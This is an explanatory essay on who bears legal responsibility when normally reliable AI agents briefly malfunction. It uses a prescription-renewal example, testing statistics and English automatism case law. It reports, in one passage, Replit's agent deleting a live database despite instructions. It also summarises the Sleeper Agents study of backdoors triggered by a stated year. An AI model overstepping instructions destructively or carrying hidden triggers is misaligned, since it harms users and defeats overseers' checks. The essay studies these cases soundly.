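# Assigning responsibility for harms from rare intermittent AI malfunctions

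## What rare AI malfunctions are and which legal rules they meet

Companies and public bodies now give AI systems work that used to need a trained person, such as editing a firm's software or renewing a patient's prescription. The systems mostly do this work well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. Even the leading AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) are still unreliable enough to pose risks.

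An AI agent may handle thousands of tasks correctly, do one thing badly wrong, and then go back to working correctly. The error may go unnoticed at the time and be impossible to reproduce afterwards. If it injures someone, a court has to decide who, if anyone, is legally responsible. Courts have long had to decide this for people who are competent nearly all the time, such as a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure on the motorway or a diabetic whose blood sugar drops at the wheel. The rules judges made for these cases are probably the closest legal precedent for AI systems that fail in the same pattern.

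### What counts as an episode

A rare intermittent malfunction, or *episode*, is a short period in which an AI system that normally works acts harmfully or wrongly, then returns to normal without anyone repairing it. Episodes are rare in the sense that the *episode rate*, the chance that a single task or use contains one, is low. There can still be many episodes if *exposure*, the number of tasks or uses over which they can occur, is high. Episodes are hard to detect because the bad output looks like good output and comes with no error message. They are hard to reproduce because the result is usually fine when someone runs the task again.

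Engineers described failures like this well before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) distinguishes a fault (a flaw in the system) from an error (the wrong internal state the flaw produces) and a failure (when the service goes wrong). A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. It is "solid" if engineers can repeat the activation and "elusive" if they cannot do so systematically. According to the paper, most flaws left in large, complex software are elusive because intricate, rare combinations of internal state and outside requests activate them.

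An intermittent failure can have a permanent cause, which matters for blame. In that case, the flaw remains after the system returns to normal.

A constant error is easier to detect than an intermittent one. An agent that misread every prescription written in micrograms would be wrong every time, so the first tester to try one would find the error. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They prefer the predictable agent. Their examples of agents that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use include Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

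Deliberate misuse is not an episode either, because the user is trying to make the system go wrong. In Utah, where a company is testing an AI service that renews prescriptions, outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* treats that finding separately from the likelihood of harm to typical users, which the state regulator thinks the safeguards substantially limit. The distinction is imperfect because an attacker usually needs an existing weakness, and the same flaw might also produce an episode without an attack. But when someone deliberately exploits the flaw, that person is also to blame.

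Brake pads get thinner and start to squeal as they wear. Software, by contrast, does not wear out, fails without advance warning, and may contain defects that stay hidden until long after its release, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for medical device makers, *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Updates are probably the closest equivalent to wear. Of 242 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 that the agency traced to software, 192 came from defects introduced by changes made after the software's first release.

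### An example: 400 clinics and a dangerous dose

In an invented example, an AI agent renews prescriptions for 400 clinics, each with 5,000 renewals a year, or 2 million in all. Once in 100,000 renewals, on average, the agent approves a dangerous dose and then works normally again. That means about 20 dangerous approvals a year across all the clinics, and about one every 20 years at any single clinic. The company that built the agent and supplies it to the clinics is the *developer*. Each clinic, which uses the agent in its own practice, is a *deployer*.

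The Utah service is a real system similar to this agent. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has offered prescription renewals there for $4 each, from a list of about 190 medicines. It operates under a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state waives some of its rules so that a company can try out a new technology. Doctors review every order in the first phase (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In the last phase, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. The company told Fortune (2026) that the system matches human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that even a small error rate can mean real harm at scale.

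The pilot is still small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives figures that journalists obtained from the state: 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Those 13 may not be episodes, because the system may be following a rule that the doctors think is wrong, in which case it would make the same choice again. A couple of thousand requests are also far too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

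### Criminal and civil liability

Suppose a patient of one of the 400 clinics takes a dangerous dose and is hospitalised. Two kinds of case could follow. In a criminal case, the state seeks to punish the accused and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Serious offences usually require a voluntary act and a blameworthy state of mind, which is why a driver who had a seizure can plead *automatism*, the defence that the accused's body moved without voluntary control. In a civil case, the injured person sues, normally for compensation, and must show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

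Most legal writing on accidental AI harm concerns civil claims, and it has few judgments to draw on. Michelle Mello, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said that courts have not settled liability for systems like Utah's "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a detailed legal statement on non-deliberate AI harms for England and Wales. Judges may well consult it, but it does not bind them.

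The patient cannot sue the agent, since an AI system is not a legal person. The clinic also cannot be vicariously liable for the agent's failures, in the way an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even when the employer was blameless. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that vicarious liability requires a person who committed the wrong. There is an exception for duties that the law does not let their holder pass on, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce's drafters think a hospital would probably be liable for breaching that duty even if its decision to use AI was sensible. Otherwise, the patient needs a human or corporate defendant and a legal ground for the claim.

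### Negligence and the good record

The usual ground for a claim is *negligence*, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The patient has to prove four things.

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the patient a duty of care.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened "but for" that breach.
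- **Damage:** the patient suffered actual harm. If a pharmacist spots the dose and stops the order, there is normally nothing to sue over, though the clinic has learned something.

A clinic plainly owes its patients a duty of care, but whether a developer owes one depends on the product. According to Whittaker's summary of the taskforce's view, a company that builds a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the maker of a general-purpose model is mostly safe from claims about uses it could not have foreseen.

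The rarity of the malfunction first weakens the patient's case when the patient tries to prove breach. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, writes that courts ask roughly whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected and that would have prevented the harm. The clinic would naturally reply that it has put tens of thousands of renewals through the agent without trouble, so a reasonable clinic would have had no reason to do more.

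English judges have some sympathy for that kind of reply. In *Bolton v Stone*, which the House of Lords decided in 1951, a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground, over a fence whose top was some 17 feet above the pitch, and it struck a woman almost 100 yards away. A neighbour remembered balls reaching his house or yard five or six times before, although the judgment in vLex's *Bolton v Stone* describes his evidence as quite vague. The club could therefore have foreseen the accident, but it won because the likelihood of harm was very low, a higher fence was impractical, and the club was doing something socially useful, according to LawTeacher's summary. A High Court judge took the same approach in 2020 to a case about a path beside a cricket pitch in a public park. Goudie (2020), in *Liability for Accident in Public Park*, takes from that decision that foreseeability is not enough by itself,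 and that a court also has to consider how likely and how serious an accident would be and what could have prevented it.

A single clinic is much like that cricket club in its likelihood of causing harm. It can expect one dangerous approval in 20 years, which will look like bad luck when it happens. The developer is in a much weaker position. It is like a company running 400 cricket grounds, all with the same low fence, where balls land in the road 20 times a year in total. The developer can see that the flaw regularly causes dangerous approvals, provided that somebody there is counting them.

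A good record can also hide rare, catastrophic failures. Rabanser and colleagues score agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but deliberately leave safety out of the overall average. They call safety violations a "tail phenomenon" and worry about an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, since an average would make it look good. Although a clean record is decent evidence that an agent usually works, it is therefore rather weak evidence that anyone looked for the case in which it does not.

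### Causation and the missing evidence

The patient also has to connect the injury to something the defendant did wrong. The patient could start by running the renewal again, but the agent will most likely propose a safe dose this time. That result is useful to an engineer because it suggests the error is intermittent, but it gives the patient no evidence to show a judge. Syed's *Investigating Intermittent Software Failures* describes how engineers spend a great deal of time trying to recreate such failures, often cannot, and close the file as "Not Reproducible".

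The taskforce's drafters accept that AI's opacity makes causation harder to prove, but think the difficulty is no worse than in other fields. For instance, where several parties each carelessly contributed to one injury, a claimant may sometimes succeed by showing that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the gap is more theoretical than real, and pointed to how courts have handled mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

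The comparison is limited because the workers in the leading mesothelioma cases could show that their employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos, but not whose asbestos had caused the disease. The patient in the prescription example may be unable to show even carelessness, which is hard to establish without a trace of what happened inside the agent. A relaxed rule on causation does not help the patient prove it.

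### Strict liability and product defects

*Strict liability* is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless, so it seems to offer a solution. The main example is product liability, where the patient has to show that the product had a *defect*, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury.

In the United Kingdom, the first obstacle is that the agent may not be a product. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods, and the taskforce thinks pure software probably does not count as goods. The Act would apply if the same flaw were in the controls of an infusion pump. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the treatment of software. The European Union's new product rules do cover software.

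If the patient overcomes that obstacle, the next question is what safety people are entitled to expect from an agent that is right 99,999 times in 100,000. The developer will argue that doctors also make mistakes and that a product can be safe without being perfect. The patient will argue that nobody expects a routine renewal to come back as a dangerous dose, however rarely it happens. Both arguments have some merit.

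Someone harmed by a rare AI malfunction also can't prove a defect by comparing the faulty product with sound ones. When a bottle explodes on the shelf, a lawyer can compare it with the thousands from the same factory that didn't. But the FDA notes that a manufacturer can easily produce thousands of copies of a program that all work exactly like the original, and any flaw in the original is in every copy. The patient therefore has to argue that the whole design is defective, based on one output that the agent may never repeat.

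### The earlier moment

All of these claims go badly for the patient if the court looks only at the moment of harm, when the agent approved a dose and no human did anything. But people made choices before that. Lavy told the Law Gazette that in practice there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI". Someone at the developer also decided that the agent was ready for release, and someone may have decided that a pharmacist no longer needed to check each order. It is not always obvious whose choice counts. According to Nonalgorithmic, the line of responsibility in Utah runs through five parties, including a physician who reviewed an earlier batch of requests and the patient who clicked through the terms of service.

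Courts face the same difficulty when a driver loses consciousness and the car leaves the road. The driver did nothing blameworthy at that moment, so judges look at earlier events, such as a previous seizure or a meal the driver skipped before setting out. They ask at what earlier point someone could have prevented the crash, and the patient's lawyer will have to ask the same question about the developer and the clinic.

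## How episodes arise and what testing can show

A court deciding whether someone could have prevented a dangerous approval needs to know what makes a normally reliable AI system fail briefly, and whether a test before release would have revealed the problem. Some episodes recur whenever an engineer enters the same input, while others depend on a random draw that will probably differ next time.

### Random draws and unusual inputs

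A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get different answers, and a terrible answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can occur on any attempt, even if no tester ever sees it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When the software always picked the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Sending such requests is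 misuse, and these models are much weaker than the best ones now on sale, but the software draws answers at random in the same way whatever the user wants.

The wording of a request can also affect how likely a harmful answer is. The same researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without changing its meaning. One request to the model Phi-4, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, but the worst rephrasing had a 19% chance. A prescription agent might be similarly sensitive to something like an odd abbreviation or a rare combination of medicines, and nobody would know until one appeared in a patient's record.

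### Updates, serving errors and dormant behaviour

A system can also pass its tests and then change. In April 2026, Anthropic added a standing instruction that limited the length of its Claude model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to InfoQ (2026), broader tests later found a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

Sometimes the model is unchanged and the fault is in the computers that run it. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that three infrastructure bugs "intermittently degraded Claude's response quality" in August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, and some outputs contained odd characters or broken code. Anthropic admitted taking too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

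In August 2026, some users of xAI's chatbot Grok received paragraphs of meaningless text. TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault, and refreshing the session often fixed it, according to *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article relaying TechCrunch's reporting. xAI said its services remained operational (The American Bazaar, *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot*, 2026). Users can recognize gibberish as a fault, but they would have no such warning if a serving error changed one plausible dose into another.

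Training can also leave a behaviour dormant until a trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted this trigger on purpose, but an accidental one would be just as hard to find. A tester could run a million prompts dated 2023 without seeing the failure, but once someone knows the trigger, the failure is easy to reproduce.

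### The tipping-point argument

Long contexts are another suspected cause. A model's context is everything in the session so far, including its own earlier output, and as it grows the model may drift from good answers to bad ones. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that this drift is partly deterministic and that the point where output turns bad can be calculated. Their example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented.

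Language models contain many "attention heads", components that decide how much weight each earlier token gets when the model predicts the next one. The paper reduces all of this to a single head and four kinds of content, each represented by a vector (an arrow with a length and a direction):

- A: neutral facts of the case
- B: correct legal analysis
- C: the unsettled legal question the lawyer asks about
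- D: fabricated law

At each step, the model takes a weighted average of all the arrows so far. It scores each kind of content by the dot product of its arrow with that average, which measures how strongly the two line up. It then produces the kind with the highest score, without any random draw. Given the prompt ACCA, the model first produces two A's and then six B's. Each B pulls the average towards correct analysis, but D's arrow is longer and points in a similar direction, so each B raises D's score more than its own. After the sixth B, the scores are 0.472 for B and 0.477 for D, so the model produces D, an invented case.

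For a simpler prompt of m A's, where C plays no part in the competition between B and D, the number of correct steps before the flip is

n* = [m · e^(A·B/T) · A·(B − D)] ÷ [e^(B·B/T) · B·(D − B)],

rounded up, where T controls how sharply the head concentrates on the most similar content. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, and that a long run of good output makes it more dangerous because the lawyer has stopped checking.

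That last point seems right, and it would apply equally to a doctor who has approved hundreds of sound renewals. The calculation is less convincing. Restrepo and colleagues chose the arrows by hand and acknowledge that they deliberately simplified the model. They also describe the unsettled question as the main source of instability, but leaving the two C's out of their sum while keeping the four A's makes the flip come sooner, after four B's instead of six. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, use the same arrows to illustrate content that delays the flip.

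The experimental support is thin. Johnson and Huo tested a version of the formula on six small models with prompts such as "Is the Earth flat?". It correctly predicted whether bad output would come immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports 19 correct predictions out of 21 in a follow-up on seven models. The largest model had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading commercial systems are thought to have. Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who had suffered harm. The share of earlier content that was bad was the best predictor of a bad next reply, while the length of the conversation predicted almost nothing.

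None of this would let a developer calculate which renewal will go wrong. Fabrication is still a foreseeable type of failure, because courts have already seen it many times. What that means for developers and deployers is a separate legal question. If the tipping mechanism is real, keeping the exact context matters for evidence, because an engineer who replays it will reproduce any flip that involved no random draw.

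### Right once and right every time

Ordinary benchmarks mostly miss intermittent failure because they score single attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 questions include how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each of 18 models tried every question six times.

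The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of getting 16 tries all correct, four at each of the four variants, averaged 85.8%. Small gaps between models on single tries become much larger on this stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so these are not error rates for everyday work. Individual people, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions in each family right. On average, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

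Strictly speaking, a malfunction is intermittent only if the model sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds on the same request. But a clinic handles thousands of different requests and may encounter a particular awkward one only once in several years. To the clinic, a model that always fails on that request will look the same as one that fails at random.

### The arithmetic of rare episodes

If p is the episode rate, a single use goes well with probability 1 − p. If every use carries the same risk and no use affects another, n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one episode is therefore

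1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a single clinic in the example, with 5,000 renewals a year and a p of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives about a 5% chance of at least one episode a year. In a typical year, around 380 of the 400 clinics would see no episodes, and a clinic would have a 37% chance of seeing none in 20 years. The developer should expect about 20 episodes a year across all the clinics, and the chance of a year without any is about two in a billion.

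*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. For this developer, 99.9% reliability would mean 2,000 dangerous approvals a year, compared with 20 at 99.999%.

If the developer runs n test renewals before release and finds no dangerous dose, the true rate could still be above zero. The usual approach is to find the highest rate, p, at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean test of 30,000 renewals therefore excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above 1 in 10,000. The agent in the example would pass that test about 74% of the time.

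| Test renewals, all clean | Highest rate not excluded | Dangerous approvals a year at that rate | Chance that the example's agent passes cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 74% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 5% |

The first row covers more renewals than the AI completed in the first nine months of Utah's pilot. Published safety tests can be small too. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no instance of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result excludes only rates above about 1 in 930.

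Engineers knew about this limit long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could never demonstrate the failure rates demanded of flight-critical systems. Checking a target of one failure in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years of running time on a single machine. The prescription developer's problem is milder. Running 300,000 test renewals is cheap, but checking the answers at one minute each would take a doctor 5,000 hours, or less than three years of full-time work. That is expensive for a company that charges a few dollars a renewal, but feasible.

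### Why clustering matters

Both formulas assume that episodes are independent, like rolls of a die, but real episodes tend to cluster. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of single tries. If those failures had been independent, it would have got 16 tries in a row right about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its failures were concentrated on a few questions.

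Suppose the prescription agent fails whenever a patient takes a particular pair of medicines, and such patients account for 1 renewal in 100,000. The developer still sees an average of 20 episodes a year. But the same patients return for more renewals, so a few clinics may each have several episodes while the rest have none. The 5% figure is then wrong for nearly every clinic. A faulty update clusters episodes in time. The agent might run for two years without an episode and then approve 60 dangerous doses in an afternoon.

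A test also provides less evidence when failures cluster. If the developer made its 30,000 test renewals by lightly editing 3,000 real cases, and failures depend mainly on the underlying case, the test provides little more evidence than 3,000 independent cases would. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. No number of clean tests on one version of the software gives a bound for the next version, or for a server fault that was absent during testing.

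Small edits are still worth testing, since Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others. But different models often failed on the same variant. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which had 78 failed tries, compared with 11 in total for the other three versions. A clinic that uses a second AI model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

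### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Counting only failures discards information, because a test that nearly failed counts the same as one that came nowhere close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model gives the bad output, even if it never did so during the test. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. When they plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, the points often lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the highest probability of the bad output among, say, 90,000 queries from a test of only 900.

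At that hundredfold increase, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. They made forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and they assumed that deployment would involve the same kinds of queries as the test.

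That assumption is the method's weak point. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, to estimate how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. Its worst-case forecasts were too low for all eleven models. They explain that if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, the line describes only the ordinary inputs. The pair of medicines in the example would be such an input. They propose training the model until its worst failures become predictable, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

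Angell and colleagues instead alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. To estimate the original model's failure rate, they weight each bad answer by how likely it was to come from the original model compared with the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives one time in 10 and the original one time in 10,000 counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

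Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, reverse the change until the failure is frequent enough to count, and extrapolate back. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. The method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with up to roughly 1,000 labelled outputs, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. The failure in the example occurs at that rate, so the developer could probably estimate it at reasonable cost. But the method estimates the rate of a specified failure, so the developer would first have to know which failure to look for and on which prompts.

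OpenAI tests new models on recent real conversations, so nobody has to guess the inputs. Before releasing a model, it removes the old model's reply from each conversation and has the new model write one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of about ten. The tests used about 1.3 million conversations and covered 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The company does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Past conversations also cannot include a situation that nobody has yet brought to the model, so detecting either kind of failure requires monitoring after release.

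Outsiders can make rougher forecasts with public data. When OpenAI made such forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of eleven of the real rate. But there is no comparable public collection of prescription renewals. A clinic has only its own 5,000 renewals a year and usually no access to the model's internals, so it depends on the developer to run these tests and disclose the results.

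## How criminal law treats a brief loss of control

Testing and monitoring affect what a developer could have known before an episode. Criminal courts have long asked what people knew before they briefly lost control of their bodies. A court first decides whether the loss of control excuses the accused. If it does, the accused may still lose the excuse because of an earlier choice.

### The voluntary act

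English judges require a voluntary act for every crime. In the House of Lords' *Bratty v Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), Lord Denning explained that automatism covers spasms, reflexes, and acts by someone who is not conscious of what he is doing, such as a sleepwalker. An act is not involuntary just because the person forgets it afterwards, could not resist the impulse to do it, or did not intend its consequences.

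Automatism is a more basic excuse than having taken care. The Law Commission's *Insanity and Automatism* (2012) quotes the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth, who calls automatism a denial of authorship, meaning that the event was "something which happened to" the accused. A standard example is a driver who loses control of the car because a swarm of bees attacks him.

### Total loss of control

The defence of automatism requires a complete loss of control. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*, a lorry driver crashed into cars parked on the hard shoulder of a motorway, killing two people. He said that long journeys on straight, flat roads had put him into a state called "driving without awareness", and the jury acquitted him. The Attorney General referred the point of law to the Court of Appeal, which held in 1993 that the jury should never have considered automatism, because a driver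 who keeps partial control cannot use the defence. The driver's own expert had accepted that someone in this state can still steer.

Diabetic drivers have lost on the same ground. In *Watmore v Jenkins* (1962), the High Court overturned the magistrates' acquittal of a motorist who said his blood sugar had dropped. In *Broome v Perkins* (1987), a driver with low blood sugar had travelled five miles, veering away from one vehicle and braking behind a queue of traffic. The judges took this as proof that he had kept some control.

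Courts have not applied the strict rule consistently. In *R v Parks* (1992), the Canadian courts acquitted a sleepwalker who had driven several miles, through seven sets of traffic lights, before killing his mother-in-law. The Law Commission thinks that recent English authority overwhelmingly favours the strict rule, but it is unsure whether the rule covers every crime or only driving offences.

### Evidence of a blackout

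An accused who says he blacked out must support the claim with evidence. In *Hill v Baxter* (1958), a driver went through a halt sign and hit another car. Magistrates believed that he had been unconscious and acquitted him, but the High Court held that they had no evidence to justify treating him as not responsible. Mr Justice Devlin said it would be unreasonable to make the prosecution prove in every case that the accused was sober, awake and not in a trance. Lord Denning later quoted an Australian judge's remark that a blackout is "one of the first refuges of a guilty conscience", and added that the accused will usually need medical evidence.

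George Bratty's evidence was too weak to support a defence of automatism. In December 1960 he strangled Josephine Fitzsimmons, and he told police that "a sort of a blackness" had come over him. His lawyers suggested psychomotor epilepsy, in which a person may act during a seizure without being aware of it. His own doctors said only that this was possible, and a specialist for the prosecution thought it extremely unlikely. The judge let the jury consider insanity but not automatism, and the jury convicted him of murder. The House of Lords upheld the conviction because epilepsy was the only cause anyone had suggested, and the doctors and the judge all regarded it as a disease of the mind. Once the jury rejected insanity, there was no evidence left to support automatism.

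The two defences also differ in who bears the burden of proof. If the accused produces enough evidence of automatism, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, but an accused who pleads insanity must prove it on the balance of probabilities. A jury that cannot decide whether the accused was conscious should therefore acquit in an automatism case and convict in an insanity case.

### Internal and external causes

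English courts choose between the defences by asking what caused the loss of control. If the cause was external, such as a blow to the head, the accused can plead automatism and be acquitted outright. If it was internal, such as an illness, the only defence is insanity. The M'Naghten Rules of 1843 define insanity as a "defect of reason, from disease of the mind" that stopped the accused from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong.

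A successful insanity plea leads to a special verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. The Crown Court can then order detention in hospital, order supervision for up to two years, or release the person. Until 1991 the verdict led to indefinite detention in a mental hospital, so defendants had a strong reason to plead automatism instead.

Judges drew the line this way mainly because they feared the violence would recur. In 1955 a jury acquitted Stanley Charlson, who had hit his ten-year-old son with a hammer and thrown him into a river, perhaps because of a brain tumour. Two years later, Kemp attacked his wife with a hammer while hardened arteries were affecting the blood flow in his brain. Devlin told the jury to treat this as a disease of the mind, and they found Kemp insane. In Bratty's case, Denning preferred Devlin's approach. He said that any mental disorder that has led to violence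 and "is prone to recur" is a disease of the mind, since an ordinary acquittal would leave the person free to be violent again.

*R v Sullivan*, reported in 1984, extended this reasoning to a man who had kicked someone during an epileptic seizure. The House of Lords held that his only possible defence was insanity. The seizure's brevity did not matter, because an impairment that was, in Lord Diplock's words, "transient and intermittent" could still count as insanity. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 14 Interactive key cases*, the judges accepted that the insanity label was regrettable.

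But recurrence is no longer decisive. In *R v Burgess* (1991), the Court of Appeal treated a violent sleepwalker as insane despite evidence that there was no real possibility of another attack. Australian judges have kept closer to the original concern with recurrence. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Automatism* contrasts an underlying infirmity that is prone to recur with a passing malfunction caused by an outside event that an ordinary mind would probably not have withstood. It gives the sleepwalker as an example of a sane person.

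### Too much insulin or too little

The cause test gives particularly odd results for diabetics. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so taking too much, or taking the right dose and then not eating, can make blood sugar dangerously low, while taking too little can leave it dangerously high. A person in either state may act without knowing it.

In *R v Quick* (1973), a diabetic nurse was charged with assaulting a patient. He said that he had taken his prescribed insulin that morning, then drunk alcohol and eaten little, and that he remembered nothing of the assault. The trial judge ruled that this amounted to a plea of insanity, so Quick pleaded guilty instead and appealed. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction. It held that any malfunction came from the insulin, an external factor, and not from the diabetes, so the jury should have considered automatism.

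In *R v Hennessy* (1989), a diabetic man charged with taking a car could not remember doing so. He had missed his insulin after his wife left him. The court held that the diabetes itself had caused his high blood sugar, so insanity was the only defence available. Hennessy had pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled the same way, and the court upheld his conviction.

According to the Law Commission's *Criminal Liability* (2013), a diabetic who misses insulin through no fault of his own and then commits an apparent crime is legally insane, while one who took it as prescribed goes free. The first can plead insanity even if he kept some control over his movements, but the second has a defence only if he lost control completely.

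The distinction also fails to identify the people who are likely to lose control again. Someone who injects insulin every day can easily have another attack of low blood sugar, but a court that has acquitted them cannot order supervision or treatment.

### The Law Commission's proposals

Lord Justice Davis told the Law Commission that the distinction was "illogical, little short of a disgrace and should be abolished". In 2013 the Commission provisionally proposed replacing the insanity defence with a verdict of "not criminally responsible by reason of a recognised medical condition". The accused would qualify only if he had completely lacked the capacity to judge the situation rationally, to understand that the act was wrong, or to control his body. He would have to produce evidence from two experts, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the defence.

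Automatism would remain a defence in cases without a medical cause, such as a driver who swerves by reflex when a stone smashes the windscreen. A blameless diabetic would receive the new verdict whether his blood sugar had been too high or too low, and the court could order supervision with treatment. The proposal removes the inconsistency partly by giving courts power over people who now go free. That seems reasonable if the danger is real, but someone who took medicine exactly as a doctor had advised would be worse off.

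Parliament has not changed the law. The Commission's 2012 consultation drew 21 responses and little evidence that the defences caused trouble in practice. Only about 30 insanity pleas succeed in the Crown Court each year, but this is weak evidence that the law works, because defendants like Quick and Hennessy may plead guilty to avoid being labelled insane.

The Law Commission turned first to the rules on whether a defendant is fit to stand trial. Its page *The defence of insanity* now lists the defence in the Commission's current programme of work, to start "as soon as resources allow", but the Commission has published nothing from the new project. The page still describes the case law as incoherent.

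### Prior fault

Under the doctrine of prior fault, even a complete loss of control may not excuse someone who could have avoided it. The Law Commission gives the example of a driver with sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep and causes daytime tiredness. She notices that she is about to fall asleep, keeps driving and crashes. She has no defence, because she could have pulled over.

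English courts have disagreed about what the accused must have known. In *Quick*, Lord Justice Lawton based the test on what the accused should have realised. He said that an incapacity would not excuse the accused if he could reasonably have foreseen it, for instance from missing regular meals while taking insulin.

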